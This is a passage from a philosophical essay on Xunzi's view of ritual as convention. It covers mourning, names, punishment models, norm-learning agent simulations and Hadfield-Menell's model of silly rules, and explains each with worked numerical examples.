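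There is a better case that the length of mourning for a parent fits its purpose. Xunzi compares grief to an injury: "When a wound is colossal, its duration is long." The "three years" of mourning end after 25 months, just inside the third year. The Chinese Text Project's *San Nian Wen*, a chapter of the *Record of Rites* that parallels part of Xunzi's chapter 19, explains how the kings chose this length. Mourning for the closest relatives ends after a year because by then the seasons have completed their cycle and everything in nature has started again. The kings doubled this period for parents to give it more weight, and set nine months or less for more distant relatives.

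A year is a natural length, then, but doubling it is much less so, since eighteen months would also have given parents more weight. In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, his disciple Zai Wo proposes cutting the mourning period to one year because the old grain is finished by then and the new grain is in. Confucius answers that parents carry a child for its first three years. The Mohists objected that long mourning kept farmers from their fields and officials from their posts.

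Mourning needs an end date of some kind. The same chapter warns that grief has no end if people give in to it, so the kings set a limit. The exact month matters less than everyone knowing it, because a son who returns to work in the agreed month does not have to prove that he has grieved enough.

The historian Wang Guowei (1877–1927) asked how the kings could have founded rites on human emotions if human nature is bad. Li Chenyang argues that the claim holds within Xunzi's own framework. One possible explanation is that Xunzi called our nature bad because unrestrained desires lead to conflict, whereas grief for a parent does not bring a son into conflict with his neighbours.

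In *Analects* 9.3, Confucius distinguishes two kinds of change in ritual. Ritual called for a ceremonial cap of hemp, but people had begun to wear silk. Confucius said silk was more economical and followed the majority. The twelfth-century commentator Zhu Xi explains that the hemp cap took 2,400 fine threads and was hard to weave. Ritual also required a subject to bow to his lord at the foot of the steps, before going up into the hall, but people now bowed at the top. Confucius called this arrogant and kept bowing below, though it set him against the majority.

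The material of the cap was arbitrary, and the new one cost less. The place of the bow looks equally arbitrary, since a bow at the top is still a bow, but it is less so for two reasons. Standing lower and farther off is a fairly natural way to show deference. And once people know the old place, the lord can read something into a move to the top, whatever bowing there might have meant had custom started there. In Bicchieri's terms, Confucius's preference about caps depended on what others did, while his preference about bowing did not, so for him the bow was closer to a moral rule.

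A group may be able to adopt either of two rules even though its members prefer different ones. Flanagan (2019), in *Modern Times and Modern Rites*, imagines a coffee line run on "elders first" instead of "first come, first served". Either rule settles who gets the next cup. Flanagan points out that "elders first" would need some method other than a queue. A queue shows only the order of arrival, so customers would have to compare ages each time someone walked in, and a young man might wait all morning while older people kept arriving. An old man with bad knees, however, would no longer have to stand. Young and old therefore rank the two rules differently, which violates Lewis's requirement of shared preferences. All of them would still choose either rule over a scrum at the counter.

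Flanagan's other example, placing the fork to the left of the plate, is much closer to being purely arbitrary. A fork on the right would be just as easy to find. The fork's position matters only to whether the host has set the table correctly.

### Are rites like names?

Xunzi clearly described arbitrary rules that bind once people accept them, but he was writing about language. In Chapter 22, on the correct use of names, he writes that "Names have no inherent appropriateness" (in the translation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses). He adds that people assign names by agreement or decree, and that once an assignment has become custom, the name counts as appropriate and any use that departs from it counts as inappropriate. For example, nothing about a horse makes one sound the right name for it, but a speaker who now chooses his own sound is making a mistake. Xunzi's view of names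 is very close to Lewis's picture.

Scholars disagree about whether Xunzi thought of ritual in the same way. *Xunzi and the "Great Pattern"* (Hagen, 2021) defends a constructivist reading, in which sages and exemplary people made the Way, the right manner of living together, and could have made it somewhat differently. Hagen suggests that a rite might become binding much as a name does, when people take up admirable conduct and it becomes tradition. He relies partly on passages like the saying in chapter 9 that exemplary people produce order. *Ritual and the Subjunctive* (Seligman, Weller and colleagues, 2008) also starts from Xunzi when it describes the shared world that ritual creates as "just one possible alternative".

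Realist readers hold that the rites follow a pattern that exists independently of the people who perform them. Aaron Stalnaker bases this on Xunzi's phrase *dali* 大理, which he translates as "the Great Pattern". Hagen answers that the phrase can simply mean the significant patterns of the world, which people may have helped shape. He concedes that the evidence is not decisive and claims only that his reading is more consistent.

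Paul Goldin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Xunzi, sides with the realists. He denies that rituals are merely efficient conventions, because Xunzi says they fit the distinctions human beings draw by nature. Constructivists most often cite chapter 8, where Xunzi says that the Way is neither Heaven's nor Earth's but what people take as the Way. Goldin, following the ninth-century commentator Yang Liang, thinks Xunzi meant only that people should look for guidance in the regular practices of human life instead of in omens. He also cites Xunzi's statement that the world does not have two Ways.

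Xunzi's comparison in chapter 17 suggests how much of each reading one can keep. He says the sages marked the Way with rituals, as people who ford a river mark the treacherous spots. A marker can be a post, a pile of stones or a painted board, as long as travellers recognize it, but it must stand at the treacherous spot or people may drown. On this picture, the number of coffin layers is a matter of choice, like the marker's paint, while the difference between parents and distant cousins is given, like the river bed. This fits most of what Xunzi says about particular rites. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats particular rituals as human creations, while leaving open whether people created the Way as a whole.

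Comparing ritual to signs that mark a river bed leaves open whether the sages only marked distinctions that already existed. The distinction between old and young plausibly exists in nature, but the one between a grand officer and a knight is harder to find there. This difference in rank is a constructivist's best evidence that the sages created some distinctions themselves.

Xunzi's position is uncertain even on names. Hutton, in *Prologue to the “Zhengming” Chapter of the Xunzi*, explains that one sentence in chapter 22 has two possible translations. A new sage king would either keep the old names and change the bad new ones back, or keep some old names and create some new ones. If the first translation is right, Xunzi thought that names were arbitrary and still wanted nobody to alter them. These views are consistent because every change risks confusion, even when the new name is no worse.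 The same reasoning would support keeping an arbitrary rite.

### Punishment can hold almost any rule in place

In chapter 17 Xunzi also argues from survival, writing that what a hundred kings have left unchanged can serve as the connecting thread of the Way. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who build mathematical models of cultural evolution, gave a strong reason to doubt this kind of argument.

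In Boyd and Richerson's model, people interact in groups. Each person decides whether to make a sacrifice that benefits the group, and can then make a further sacrifice to penalize others. Those who follow the "moralistic" strategy cooperate, penalize anyone who does not, and penalize anyone who fails to penalize. Boyd and Richerson showed that if the penalties are heavy enough, a population of moralists is stable, because a few people who try something else do worse than the moralists around them. The result holds for any behaviour that requires a sacrifice from the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

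An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten villagers must each wear a ceremonial cap that takes 2 units of labour a year to make and has no use. Each villager who sees someone bareheaded fines him 1 and loses 0.3 himself. Going bareheaded saves 2 but brings nine fines, totalling 9. A villager who wears his cap but doesn't fine an offender saves 0.3, and the eight others fine him 1 each. Nobody gains by dropping the cap or by sparing those who do, so the rule lasts even though each villager would be better off by 2 a year without it.

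Now suppose that the 2 units of labour go into a dyke that protects the neighbours' fields. The fines and savings are the same as before. Each villager follows the rule because the fines for breaking it exceed the labour saved, so the rule would hold equally well if the labour harmed the neighbours. The size of the penalty is the only limit, so nine fines of 1 cannot sustain a rule that takes 10 units of labour to follow.

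The model explains how a rule lasts better than it explains how one starts. A lone moralist in the village would have to pay for all nine fines. The model also depends on people punishing those who fail to punish, and the evidence for that is weak. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let participants in a cooperative game reward and punish one another, and found that they did not punish people who had let defectors off. But the general lesson does not depend on this mechanism. Bicchieri describes how a norm can persist even when most of its followers dislike it. A woman who dislikes wearing a veil may take other women's veils as evidence of religious conviction, and conclude that they expect her to wear one. If all the women reason this way, they help keep up a rule that few of them want.

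People who follow a rule may also be wrong about its value. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, only men who have killed big game may eat certain cuts of meat, and a hunter may believe that anyone else who eats them will fall ill or die. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, thinks the rule is probably not the best solution to any problem of health or meat sharing, although its followers may regard it as objectively correct.

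Xunzi's argument from the hundred kings has some weight, because a rite that lasts through many reigns has survived rulers with different interests, any of whom might have dropped it if it did obvious damage. That weight depends on whether a king could have dropped the rite safely. If his ministers would have turned on him for shortening the mourning for his own father, the rite's survival under a hundred kings is little better evidence than its survival under one.

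## Where shared rules come from

Xunzi trusted the old rites partly because they had lasted and partly because he thought he knew who had made them. In chapter 23 he imagines someone asking where ritual and rightness could have come from if human nature is bad, and he answers that the sages made them. In the translation in *The People*, a chapter of readings from early Chinese texts, the sage's relation to ritual is "just like that of the potter molding clay". A potter makes pots with a skill built up by practice, not from his inborn nature, and Xunzi thinks the sages arrived at ritual in the same way, through long thought and repeated effort.

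Xunzi's word for this effort is *wei* 偽, usually translated as "artifice" or "deliberate effort". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as all the traits and habits people acquire through their own conscious actions. Chapter 23 opens with the claim that whatever is good in people is artifice. Xunzi includes the sages in this claim, since in his view they started with the same nature as everyone else.

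### The first sage

In the same chapter he compares people to warped wood, which a carpenter has to steam and press straight, and to a metal blade, which needs a whetstone. In Patricia Ebrey's translation, *Selections From Xunzi*, teachers and ritual correct people in a similar way. But the first sage had no teacher and no ritual, so it is unclear what corrected him. Warp, Weft, and Way calls this the "first sage problem".

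The potter comparison gives a partial answer. The first potter had no teacher either, and needed only clay, time and a wish for something to carry water in. The first sage could likewise have worked out a rule by himself if he had a reason to want one, so the main problem is to explain his motive. Xunzi's best-known argument in the chapter doesn't explain it. In Homer Dubs's translation, *The Nature of Man is Evil*, he asks readers to imagine removing the prince, the laws and the punishments, and predicts that the strong would rob the weak at once. That is a good reason to keep existing rules, but people who had never had any would not know that rules could prevent this.

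Li, in *Xunzi on the Origin of Goodness*, reviews the answers scholars have offered. Fung Yu-lan thought intelligence was enough. Intelligent people saw that they needed an orderly society to survive, and morals to have such a society, so they invented a moral system. Li replies that a clever person with a bad nature would use his cleverness to get more for himself. Wang Yubin (2024), in *荀子人性论平议*, an article on Xunzi's theory of human nature, takes a view closer to Fung's, tracing the goodness of ritual to planning by sage kings whose minds were attuned to the Way. Li objects to this too. He thinks Xunzi's human Way consists of what the sages established, so no mind could have been attuned to it beforehand. The objection fails if the realists are right that the Way already existed for the sages to discover.

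Other scholars think Xunzi allows people some good impulses from the start. A. C. Graham thought Xunzi saw human nature as a disorderly mixture of good and bad desires, and Wang Guowei had come to much the same view from the mourning rites. Li points out that feelings alone do not settle what the rite should be. Chapter 19 describes some people who would mourn a parent forever and others who by evening have forgotten a parent who died that morning, so someone had to choose a length of mourning that matched neither group's feelings.

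Li's own answer is to take Xunzi literally. Xunzi writes at the start of chapter 19 that the ancient kings hated disorder, and he gives the same motive in chapters 9 and 20. Hating disorder is not in itself a moral feeling. A man can hate it because it is unpleasant for him, as he hates the midsummer sun, so the first sage could have had a bad nature and still wanted rules.

Li illustrates this with a well. Everyone wants water at the same time, so people shove, some spill what they have drawn, and drawing water is slow. One day someone fed up with this suggests lining up in order of arrival. The others see that they would get their water sooner. A few strong men may have preferred the shoving, but they cannot fight everybody.

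The story is convincing because a queue helps almost everyone immediately and the man who proposes it gives up very little. Rules that require people to give up something they want, such as a ban on fishing in spring, are harder to start. A founder who acts only from dislike of disorder also has no reason to be fair. A strong man who hated the scuffle at the well could end it by making everyone else wait until he had finished. Li is reconstructing Xunzi's view and does not claim that events happened this way. However, the motive he finds in the text would explain rules that bring peace better than rules that also provide for widows and orphans.

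### Many small corrections

Picturing a single genius who designed the whole ritual system makes the regress look worse than it is. Li quotes David Nivison's suggestion that a sage only had to see a need and make a simple rule or adjust an existing one. The sage might never have seen or intended the finished system. Li adds that these people became "ancient kings" only in retrospect, much as someone may say "when grandpa was seven" without meaning that he was a grandfather at the time.

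On this reading, rites developed gradually and there was no first sage. The man who started the queue at the well only had to dislike being shoved. His grandchildren grew up with queues, so they started out with slightly better habits than he had and could notice a smaller problem, such as what to do when someone arrives with a sick child. Xunzi compares rites to markers at a river crossing, which fits this reading because people usually find out where a ford is dangerous when somebody slips there.

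According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xunzi regarded the Way as an invention of the ancient sages that needed no further adjustment, and in chapter 5 he rejected the argument that different times call for different ways. His reason was that the natural conditions of human life do not change. This is more plausible for the breeding season of fish than for the size of a state or the way it fights. A reader who thinks the rules arose through gradual correction also has to explain why that correction should have stopped with the founders of the Zhou dynasty.

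On the gradual reading, Xunzi's account is close to modern theories of cultural evolution. In these theories, customs vary, people copy one another, and some customs spread because the people or groups that have them do better. For example, a lakeside village might not fish in spring because of a story about a water spirit. It then has more fish in autumn, its families grow, and its neighbours copy both the custom and the story. Nobody needs to understand why the custom works. Xunzi's sages, by contrast, think about what they are doing, although the common people who follow them may not.

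Copying between groups also helps with a difficulty raised by Boyd and Richerson, that punishment can hold a useless rule in place as firmly as a useful one. Take a hundred villages, half of which enforce a pointless rule about caps while the other half enforce work on a dyke. Each rule is stable inside its own village. Suppose that in every generation one cap village in ten fails, or gives up its rule and copies a dyke village. After 22 generations, or 550 years at 25 years to a generation, fewer than five cap villages remain. A ruler could impose dyke work on all hundred villages in a single season, but a mistaken ruler could spread the cap rule just as quickly.

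### Ritual and grammar

Xunzi and the theorists of cultural evolution both have to assume that people can already understand one another and copy what they see. In *The Limitations of Ritual Propriety*, Fraser (2012) raises an objection to Xunzi on this point, drawn from the *Zhuangzi*, a collection of Daoist texts by many writers, some probably written in Xunzi's lifetime. The objection begins with language, because Xunzi thought a ruler had to fix the meanings of names before people could communicate reliably.

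Chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi* says that speech is more than blowing air, since speakers do say something, but that what they say "hasn't been fixed". Fraser reads this as a reductio of the view that speech depends on fixed names. If it did, and nobody had ever fixed the names, no one would ever have said anything. He finds a partial parallel in the philosopher Donald Davidson, who pointed out that we understand people who use the wrong word. If a friend says she has taken up dancing the flamingo, we know she means flamenco, though no rule of English connects the bird with the dance. Davidson concluded that our ability to communicate explains how we come to have linguistic conventions, not the other way round.

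Fraser argues that the same holds for ritual. Saying that ritual produces social order is like saying that grammar produces communication, when children talk long before anyone teaches them grammar. A king who announces a rite needs subjects who understand his words, come when he summons them and can follow a demonstration, so some order has to exist before any ritual code can. Likewise, the man who shouts "line up" at Li's well depends on a crowd that knows how to take turns.

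The *Zhuangzi* calls the underlying ability "arts of *dao*", which Fraser takes to mean a knack for picking up shared practices and joining in. A funeral in chapter 6 illustrates it best. When Master Sanghu dies, Confucius sends his disciple Zigong to help with the arrangements, and Zigong finds two of the dead man's friends singing to a zither beside the corpse. He asks whether this is ritual. They laugh and say that he does not know the point of ritual. Fraser thinks they have held a real funeral. They have gathered, acknowledged the death and addressed their friend in music, and although they made up the words, a stranger could recognize the event and take part.

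The funeral example suits Fraser's argument because the two friends want the same thing and know each other well. Grammar suits it too, because a speaker gains nothing by being the only one to break its rules. But Xunzi was mainly worried about people who want the same piece of land. Someone in that position may understand the shared practice perfectly and still do better by ignoring it. So the argument explains the origin of conventions in Lewis's sense more convincingly than that of social norms in Bicchieri's sense, which require people to give something up. It may also not extend from a few friends to a state full of strangers. Fraser grants Xunzi a more modest claim, that people carrying out a particular project may work better if they first agree on their terms.

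Xunzi accepted that people have a relevant capacity, the rightness that animals lack. Li reads this as a potential that did nothing until the sages had established ritual, since Xunzi also says that people neither have ritual and rightness by nature nor know them. The two sides therefore differ over whether the capacity worked before there were any rules. This can't be tested on the people of early China, but researchers can build a capacity into artificial agents, leave out the rules and see what happens.

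### Learning from other people's punishments

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tried this with reinforcement-learning agents that share a simulated world. Each agent can fire a beam that penalizes any agent it hits. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another, the program records an opportunity to sanction, counting firing as disapproval and not firing as approval. All the agents receive the full record, including what the agent with the opportunity could see at the time, as though gossip spread instantly and without errors. Agents also change colour according to their recent behaviour, so others can judge them at a glance. The researchers compare this to scolding a child with chocolate all over his face without having seen him take the cookie.

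The agents also have a classifier, which learns from the record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent has been doing. They have an internal motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. Nobody tells the agents which behaviour is wrong, whereas in the foraging experiments on silly rules, the experimenters write the rules in advance.

The researchers tested the agents on two collective-action problems, in which everyone gains if the group cooperates but each agent would rather leave the effort to others. Groups with the classifier free-rode less, coordinated their work better and earned more per agent. The researchers attribute these improvements to a "bandwagon" effect, in which the group magnifies patterns that arise by chance while the agents are still exploring.

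Suppose a valley does best when everyone sows the same crop, and beans and millet are about equally good. At first the villagers throw stones at random, and by chance six of the first ten hit people who sow beans. Anyone who learns from this will expect slightly more disapproval of beans than of millet. If the villagers like to punish the same people as the rest of the group, perhaps eight of the next ten stones hit bean-sowers. Before long everyone sows millet, and later arrivals may think a wise ancestor chose it.

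So a group can reach a shared rule without a sage, and the first step can be an accident. But the process favours whichever rule gets ahead early. Vinitsky and colleagues say that a group in their model, like a real society, can settle on a norm that is worse for its members than an alternative. The designers also built a good deal into the agents, which all know which acts count as sanctions, see every sanction, and want to punish along with the group. That last motive alone gives them far more to go on than Li's irritable man at the well has. The experiment supports Fraser's view that the capacity comes before the rules, but here the designers supplied the capacity.

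### Assuming that there are rules

People often pick up a custom without seeing anyone punished for breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) modelled this kind of learning in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. Their agents start by assuming that the others may be following a common set of norms while also pursuing their own interests. When an agent passes up something the others would expect it to want, they treat this as evidence of a rule.

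The simulated world has apples to eat and a river that slowly gets polluted, which makes the apples grow back more slowly. Coloured regions mark each agent's territory but have no physical effect, so an agent can enter another's territory and eat there. Agents come in three visibly different types, so duties can be attached to roles. The possible rules resemble Xunzi's allotments. For example, a prohibition might forbid taking apples from another agent's territory. An obligation might require agents of the cleaner type to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted, and another might require the other agents to pay them.

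The inference uses Bayes' rule, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a rule against taking a neighbour's apples. If the rule exists, a passer-by leaves the apples nine times in ten. If it doesn't, he still leaves them three times in ten, perhaps because he isn't hungry. Each time someone leaves the apples, the odds in favour of the rule triple. One observation raises the probability to 14 per cent, three raise it to 59 per cent and five to 93 per cent. If the next passer-by takes an apple, it falls to 65 per cent.

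In the experiments, experienced agents began with a strong belief in a particular set of norms, and newcomers began with only a weak belief in any. The newcomers learned the norms with orders of magnitude less experience than learners that adjust their habits in response to sanctions. Part of that advantage comes from their design, since the agents can see everything other agents do, have a reasonably accurate model of their world and choose from a ready-made set of possible rules. The norms also survived after all the experienced agents had "died" and novices had replaced them.

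In the experiments so far, the experimenters have played the sage by choosing the norms that the first generation believed in. But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran groups whose members began with different beliefs, and these groups converged on a stable set of norms. An agent that is unsure of the norms can pick a set at random, in proportion to how probable each set seems, and comply with it for a while. When the others see it leave the apples alone, they think it more likely that a rule forbids taking them. Some of them then comply too, which the first agent takes as confirmation. Each agent assumes that the others already know the rules, which is false at first but becomes true because they all assume it.

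This result gives Xunzi's theory some support. Agents who expect there to be a right way of doing things find one faster, and he thought a large part of the purpose of ritual education was to teach people to expect one. The result does not show that the rules they find are good. Each agent in the model also incurs an internal penalty for breaking a norm it believes in, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a high enough penalty will keep any sufficiently believed norm stable. Like the fines in Boyd and Richerson's model, this penalty can stabilize a rule regardless of its content.

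### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) used large language models as agents. These are programs trained to continue text, and their designers had not built them to learn norms. In a typical run, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each had to pick a name from a short list. The two scored points if they picked the same name and lost points if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last few meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger population.

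The populations settled on a single name anyway. This is a convention in Lewis's sense, and it arose much as Xunzi's names do in chapter 22, except that no ruler decreed it. Sometimes certain names won more often than others, even where an agent with no history showed no preference between them. A rule can therefore be arbitrary for the people who follow it even if the process that produced it favoured one outcome.

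The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. A large enough minority of such agents could overturn the established convention, and the size required varied widely with the language model and the name already in use. In a comparable experiment with people, which Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018, the tipping point was about a quarter of the group.

A simple model suggests why the threshold moves. Suppose that ordinary agents remember their last five partners and use whichever of two names they met more often. Let *c* be the share of agents committed to the new name and *x* the share of all agents using it at a given moment. An ordinary agent uses the new name if at least three of its five partners did, so in a large population *x* settles where

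*x* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(10*x*³ − 15*x*⁴ + 6*x*⁵).

If 10 per cent of agents are committed to the new name, it stalls at about 11 per cent. Once the committed share passes roughly 16.5 per cent, the new name no longer stalls and the whole population adopts it. This threshold drops to one in nine if agents remember only three partners, and rises towards one half as memory gets longer. In this model, how firmly a convention holds depends on how far back its followers remember, not on its merits.

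This gives Xunzi's kings a larger role than the story of spontaneous order suggests. A court that uses a new name in every edict, and never goes back to the old one, is a committed minority. It may be a tiny fraction of the population, but the outcome in the model depends on the share of encounters, and people who pay taxes, bring lawsuits and attend ceremonies meet officials on the very occasions when the right name matters. A king could therefore change a convention that he had not created, as long as his officials kept to the new one and his subjects were already in the habit of copying one another.

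## Arbitrary rules as evidence that a group enforces its rules

In chapter 17, Xunzi compares rituals to the posts that mark a ford, and he mainly demands that people be able to read them. "If the markers are not clear, people will fall in," he writes (Hutton's translation, quoted in Warp, Weft, and Way), and he expects chaos in a state whose rulers mark the Way unclearly. *In Search of the Dao* (2024), which compares his work with an early commentary on the *Book of Changes*, stresses how little Xunzi thought people could understand of the workings of the cosmos. Most travellers at a river are in a similar position, because they cannot see the bottom and have to trust whoever put up the posts.

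A traveller who finds fresh paint on a marker post in ankle-deep water learns nothing useful about that spot, but he learns that somebody still looks after the crossing, so he has more reason to trust the posts farther out. A silly rule could work the same way. When mourners object to a yellow suit, they make nobody safer, but a newcomer can see that people here object when someone breaks a rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their 2018 model around this idea. They argue that silly rules make a group's enforcement more legible, so members can tell more easily how reliably others will back the rules that matter.

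### Ceremonies that everyone watches

A group can also show that it supports its rules by gathering everyone in one place. *Rational Ritual* (2001), by the game theorist Michael Chwe, argues that public ceremonies create common knowledge, which Lewis required for a convention. People often want to take part in something only if others do too, so each needs to know what the others know.

Suppose two officers will each obey a new king only if the other does. If each receives a private letter saying that the king has taken the throne, neither knows whether the other has heard. Adding "your colleague has the same letter" helps a little, but each may still wonder whether the other believed that line. A proclamation in the courtyard with both men present removes these doubts, because each can see the other listening.

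*From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, an article on Chwe's book, gives the example of a presidential inauguration. The new president's words matter less than the viewers' knowledge that everyone else is watching too. Chwe uses the same idea to explain why anthems are repetitive and why the organisers of festivals in the French Revolution liked circular layouts, which let people see one another watching.

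Xunzi's village drinking ceremony can create common knowledge, since every guest sees all the others accept the order of the toasts. But common knowledge doesn't always help the people in charge. Chwe writes that people are more likely to support an authority the more others support it, and he applies this to insurgents as well as established rulers. If a guest refuses to toast in turn and nobody objects, the whole village learns at once that the order of seniority has lost support.

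A ceremony also shows only how people behave on the day. Everyone may toast politely because others are watching, which is little evidence of who would step in if they saw a theft on the road home. The 2018 model is about who would step in, which people have to judge from many small encounters.

### One encounter at a time

The model adapts an earlier one by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2012), in which a group announces its rules and relies entirely on volunteers to enforce them. Each member has to judge how many of the others are punishers, who always act against a violation they witness. In each period:

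1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group. Anyone who leaves gets 0.
2. The program pairs the remaining members at random and draws a rule, silly or important, for each pair's encounter.
3. Punishers pay a small cost, *c*, to signal that they will punish a violation, and the others see the signal.
4. Chance makes one member of each pair the potential victim and the other the bystander. They learn whether the rule is silly or important.
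5. An outsider, whom the researchers call a scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if not.
6. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way.

For example, a woman puts her basket down in a market, and a boy considers taking it. If the man at the next stall is known for shouting at thieves, the boy leaves it alone. Another day, with the same two people present, the boy considers keeping his hat on in a temple. The woman doesn't care about the hat, but she learns just as much about whether the man enforces rules.

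Let θ be the share of punishers. A victim under an important rule gets θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 on average, so if the signalling cost is ignored, the group is worth belonging to when more than half its members are punishers. At θ = 0.6, the victim gets 0.2 on average. Each member is the victim only half the time, so membership brings 0.1 per important encounter.

Members represent their beliefs about θ as a beta distribution with two counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers, and estimate θ as α/(α + β). Their starting counts reflect past experience. A member with counts of 30 and 20 and a member with counts of 1.2 and 0.8 both estimate θ at 0.6. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the first member's estimate only to 30/51, or about 0.59, but lowers the second's to 1.2/3, or 0.4, so the second no longer considers the group worth belonging to.

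The second member might still do well to stay a little longer. Someone who leaves sees no more encounters, so her opinion of the group never changes and she has no reason to come back, even if the group is sound. If she stays in a bad group, she will find out that it is bad, but every important encounter exposes her to a possible loss.

### Learning from encounters that don't matter

Silly rules let a member find out whether her group enforces its rules while losing less. The density of silly rules, *d*, is the probability that a silly rule governs an encounter. At *d* = 0.9, nine encounters in ten are silly, so she sees ten bystanders for each important encounter. If she believes that θ is 0.4, she loses 0.1 on average from one more encounter in a group with no silly rules. At *d* = 0.9, she loses 0.01 on average, plus whatever she loses by signaling.

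This comparison would be unfair if the silly encounters pushed the important ones further into the future, where they count for less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume that silly encounters are extra ones that happen in the same stretch of time. They adjust γ, the discount factor for later rewards, to

γ_*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.9, this gives an adjusted discount factor of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Without silly rules, a member's future encounters are worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, important encounters today. With the adjustment, future encounters in the dense group are worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, encounters today, of which one in ten is important, so the total is again 10. Any advantage of the dense group must then come from information.

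The table uses the counts of 1.2 and 0.8 to show how useful the information is. It gives a member's chance of making the right choice when she waits for a fixed number of encounters and then stays if she estimates θ at more than 0.5.

| Encounters seen | 60% are punishers, so she should stay | 40% are punishers, so she should leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 83% | 63% |
| 100 | 98% | 97% |

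Ten encounters help her much more in the sound group than in the failing one, because she starts out believing that the group is sound. The higher the density of silly rules, *d*, the fewer important encounters she has to risk. To see a hundred bystanders, she needs a hundred important encounters in a group with no silly rules, about ten at *d* = 0.9, and about one at *d* = 0.99.

The researchers prove that when signalling is free, the value of perfect information shrinks to zero as *d* approaches 1. This value is the difference in expected payoff between a member who knows θ from the start and an ordinary member. For the proof, they imagine a member who watches 1/√(1 − *d*) encounters and then decides once and for all. At *d* = 0.99 she watches 10 encounters, of which 0.1 on average are important. At *d* = 0.9999 she watches 100, of which 0.01 on average are important. As *d* approaches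 1, she can learn as much as she likes while risking almost nothing, and the best possible strategy must do at least as well as hers.

### False alarms and real ones

Signalling lowers members' payoffs in the simulations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting and measured time so that one step contains one important encounter per member on average. At *d* = 0.9, a step therefore takes ten rounds.

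The first simulations used groups in which 60 per cent of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of this, with prior counts of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules harmed these groups. At a signalling cost of 0.02, the densest groups collapsed quickly, while the groups with the fewest silly rules kept their size throughout. At a density of *d* = 0.9, a punisher incurs this cost ten times per step, a total of 0.2, for membership that brings her 0.1. She would do better to leave any group with a density above 0.8. In the model, punishers have the most reason to leave, and their departure makes the group worse for everyone who stays. At lower signalling costs, denser groups survived too.

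In the next simulation, 60 per cent of members were still punishers, but the researchers replaced everyone's counts with 1.2 and 0.8. This represents a false alarm, such as a rumour that nobody enforces the rules any more. When signalling reduced members' payoffs only slightly, about 75 per cent of the groups at *d* = 0.9 survived for 250 steps, with an average population of 50. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members before they stabilised.

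The advantage is real but modest in absolute terms. A quarter of the dense groups still disappeared over a false alarm, and the researchers counted a group as surviving if it had at least two members left.

Finally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the same uncertain beliefs with a true drop in the share of punishers to 40 per cent, so that members lost 0.1 per step on average and would have done better elsewhere. Most of the groups dense with silly rules collapsed within a few steps, while the others took considerably longer. The researchers count the quick collapse as a success, because members stop wasting effort on a group that no longer protects them. In the model, then, silly rules help members find out sooner whether loyalty is worthwhile, rather than making them loyal.

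Xunzi believed that ritual made a state strong, whereas silly rules in the model only reveal how strong a group already is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a ruler's ability to govern by ritual was the only thing that decided success or failure on the battlefield. If silly rules only revealed strength in real life too, a weak king who ordered extra ceremonies would mainly help his subjects notice his weakness.

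### What the model takes for granted

In the model, anyone who objects to a hat in the temple will also stop a thief. The mechanism depends on this assumption, which is doubtful because people who object to a yellow suit may ignore a friend's speeding. Suppose that 60 of 100 neighbours would stop a thief. Of those 60, 48 also object to the hat, as do 16 of the other 40. A stranger who sees someone object can be 75 per cent sure that this person would stop a thief, up from 60 per cent. This is useful evidence, but in the model she would be certain. If objecting to hats were equally common in both groups, seeing someone object would leave her estimate at 60 per cent.

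Xunzi knew that a state could keep up its ceremonies and neglect everything else. In Seiwert's excerpts from chapter 17, he says that people should fear badly ploughed fields, unfair government and grain so expensive that the dead lie along the roads, not falling stars and eclipses. A government could beat drums at every eclipse while its fields were badly ploughed and its people starved. A visitor who judged it by its eclipse ceremonies would be badly misled, and a ruler who knew that visitors judged him this way would have a reason to spend money on the ceremonies.

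The model also fixes each member's type. A punisher loses *c* and gets nothing that a non-punisher doesn't also get, so anyone free to choose would stop punishing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by citing a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, in which people who signal their readiness to punish can resist free-riders. Fixed types are reasonable for a short crisis, when people's characters change less than their beliefs about one another, but less so over generations, the scale on which Xunzi thought ritual worked.

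Members in the model know all the rules from the start, so it leaves out newcomers, who would have more to learn with every extra rule. Silly rules may help existing members while confusing newcomers, at least until the newcomers have learned them.

The model also leaves out the cost of obeying silly rules, because the only agents who obey or break rules in it are scofflaws, who don't belong to the group. Awá men, by contrast, make their own arrows, and they cannot hunt while they are smoking feathers. Members of a real group bear the costs of both obeying and enforcing its silly rules, so the density at which silly rules stop being worthwhile is probably lower than the simulations suggest.

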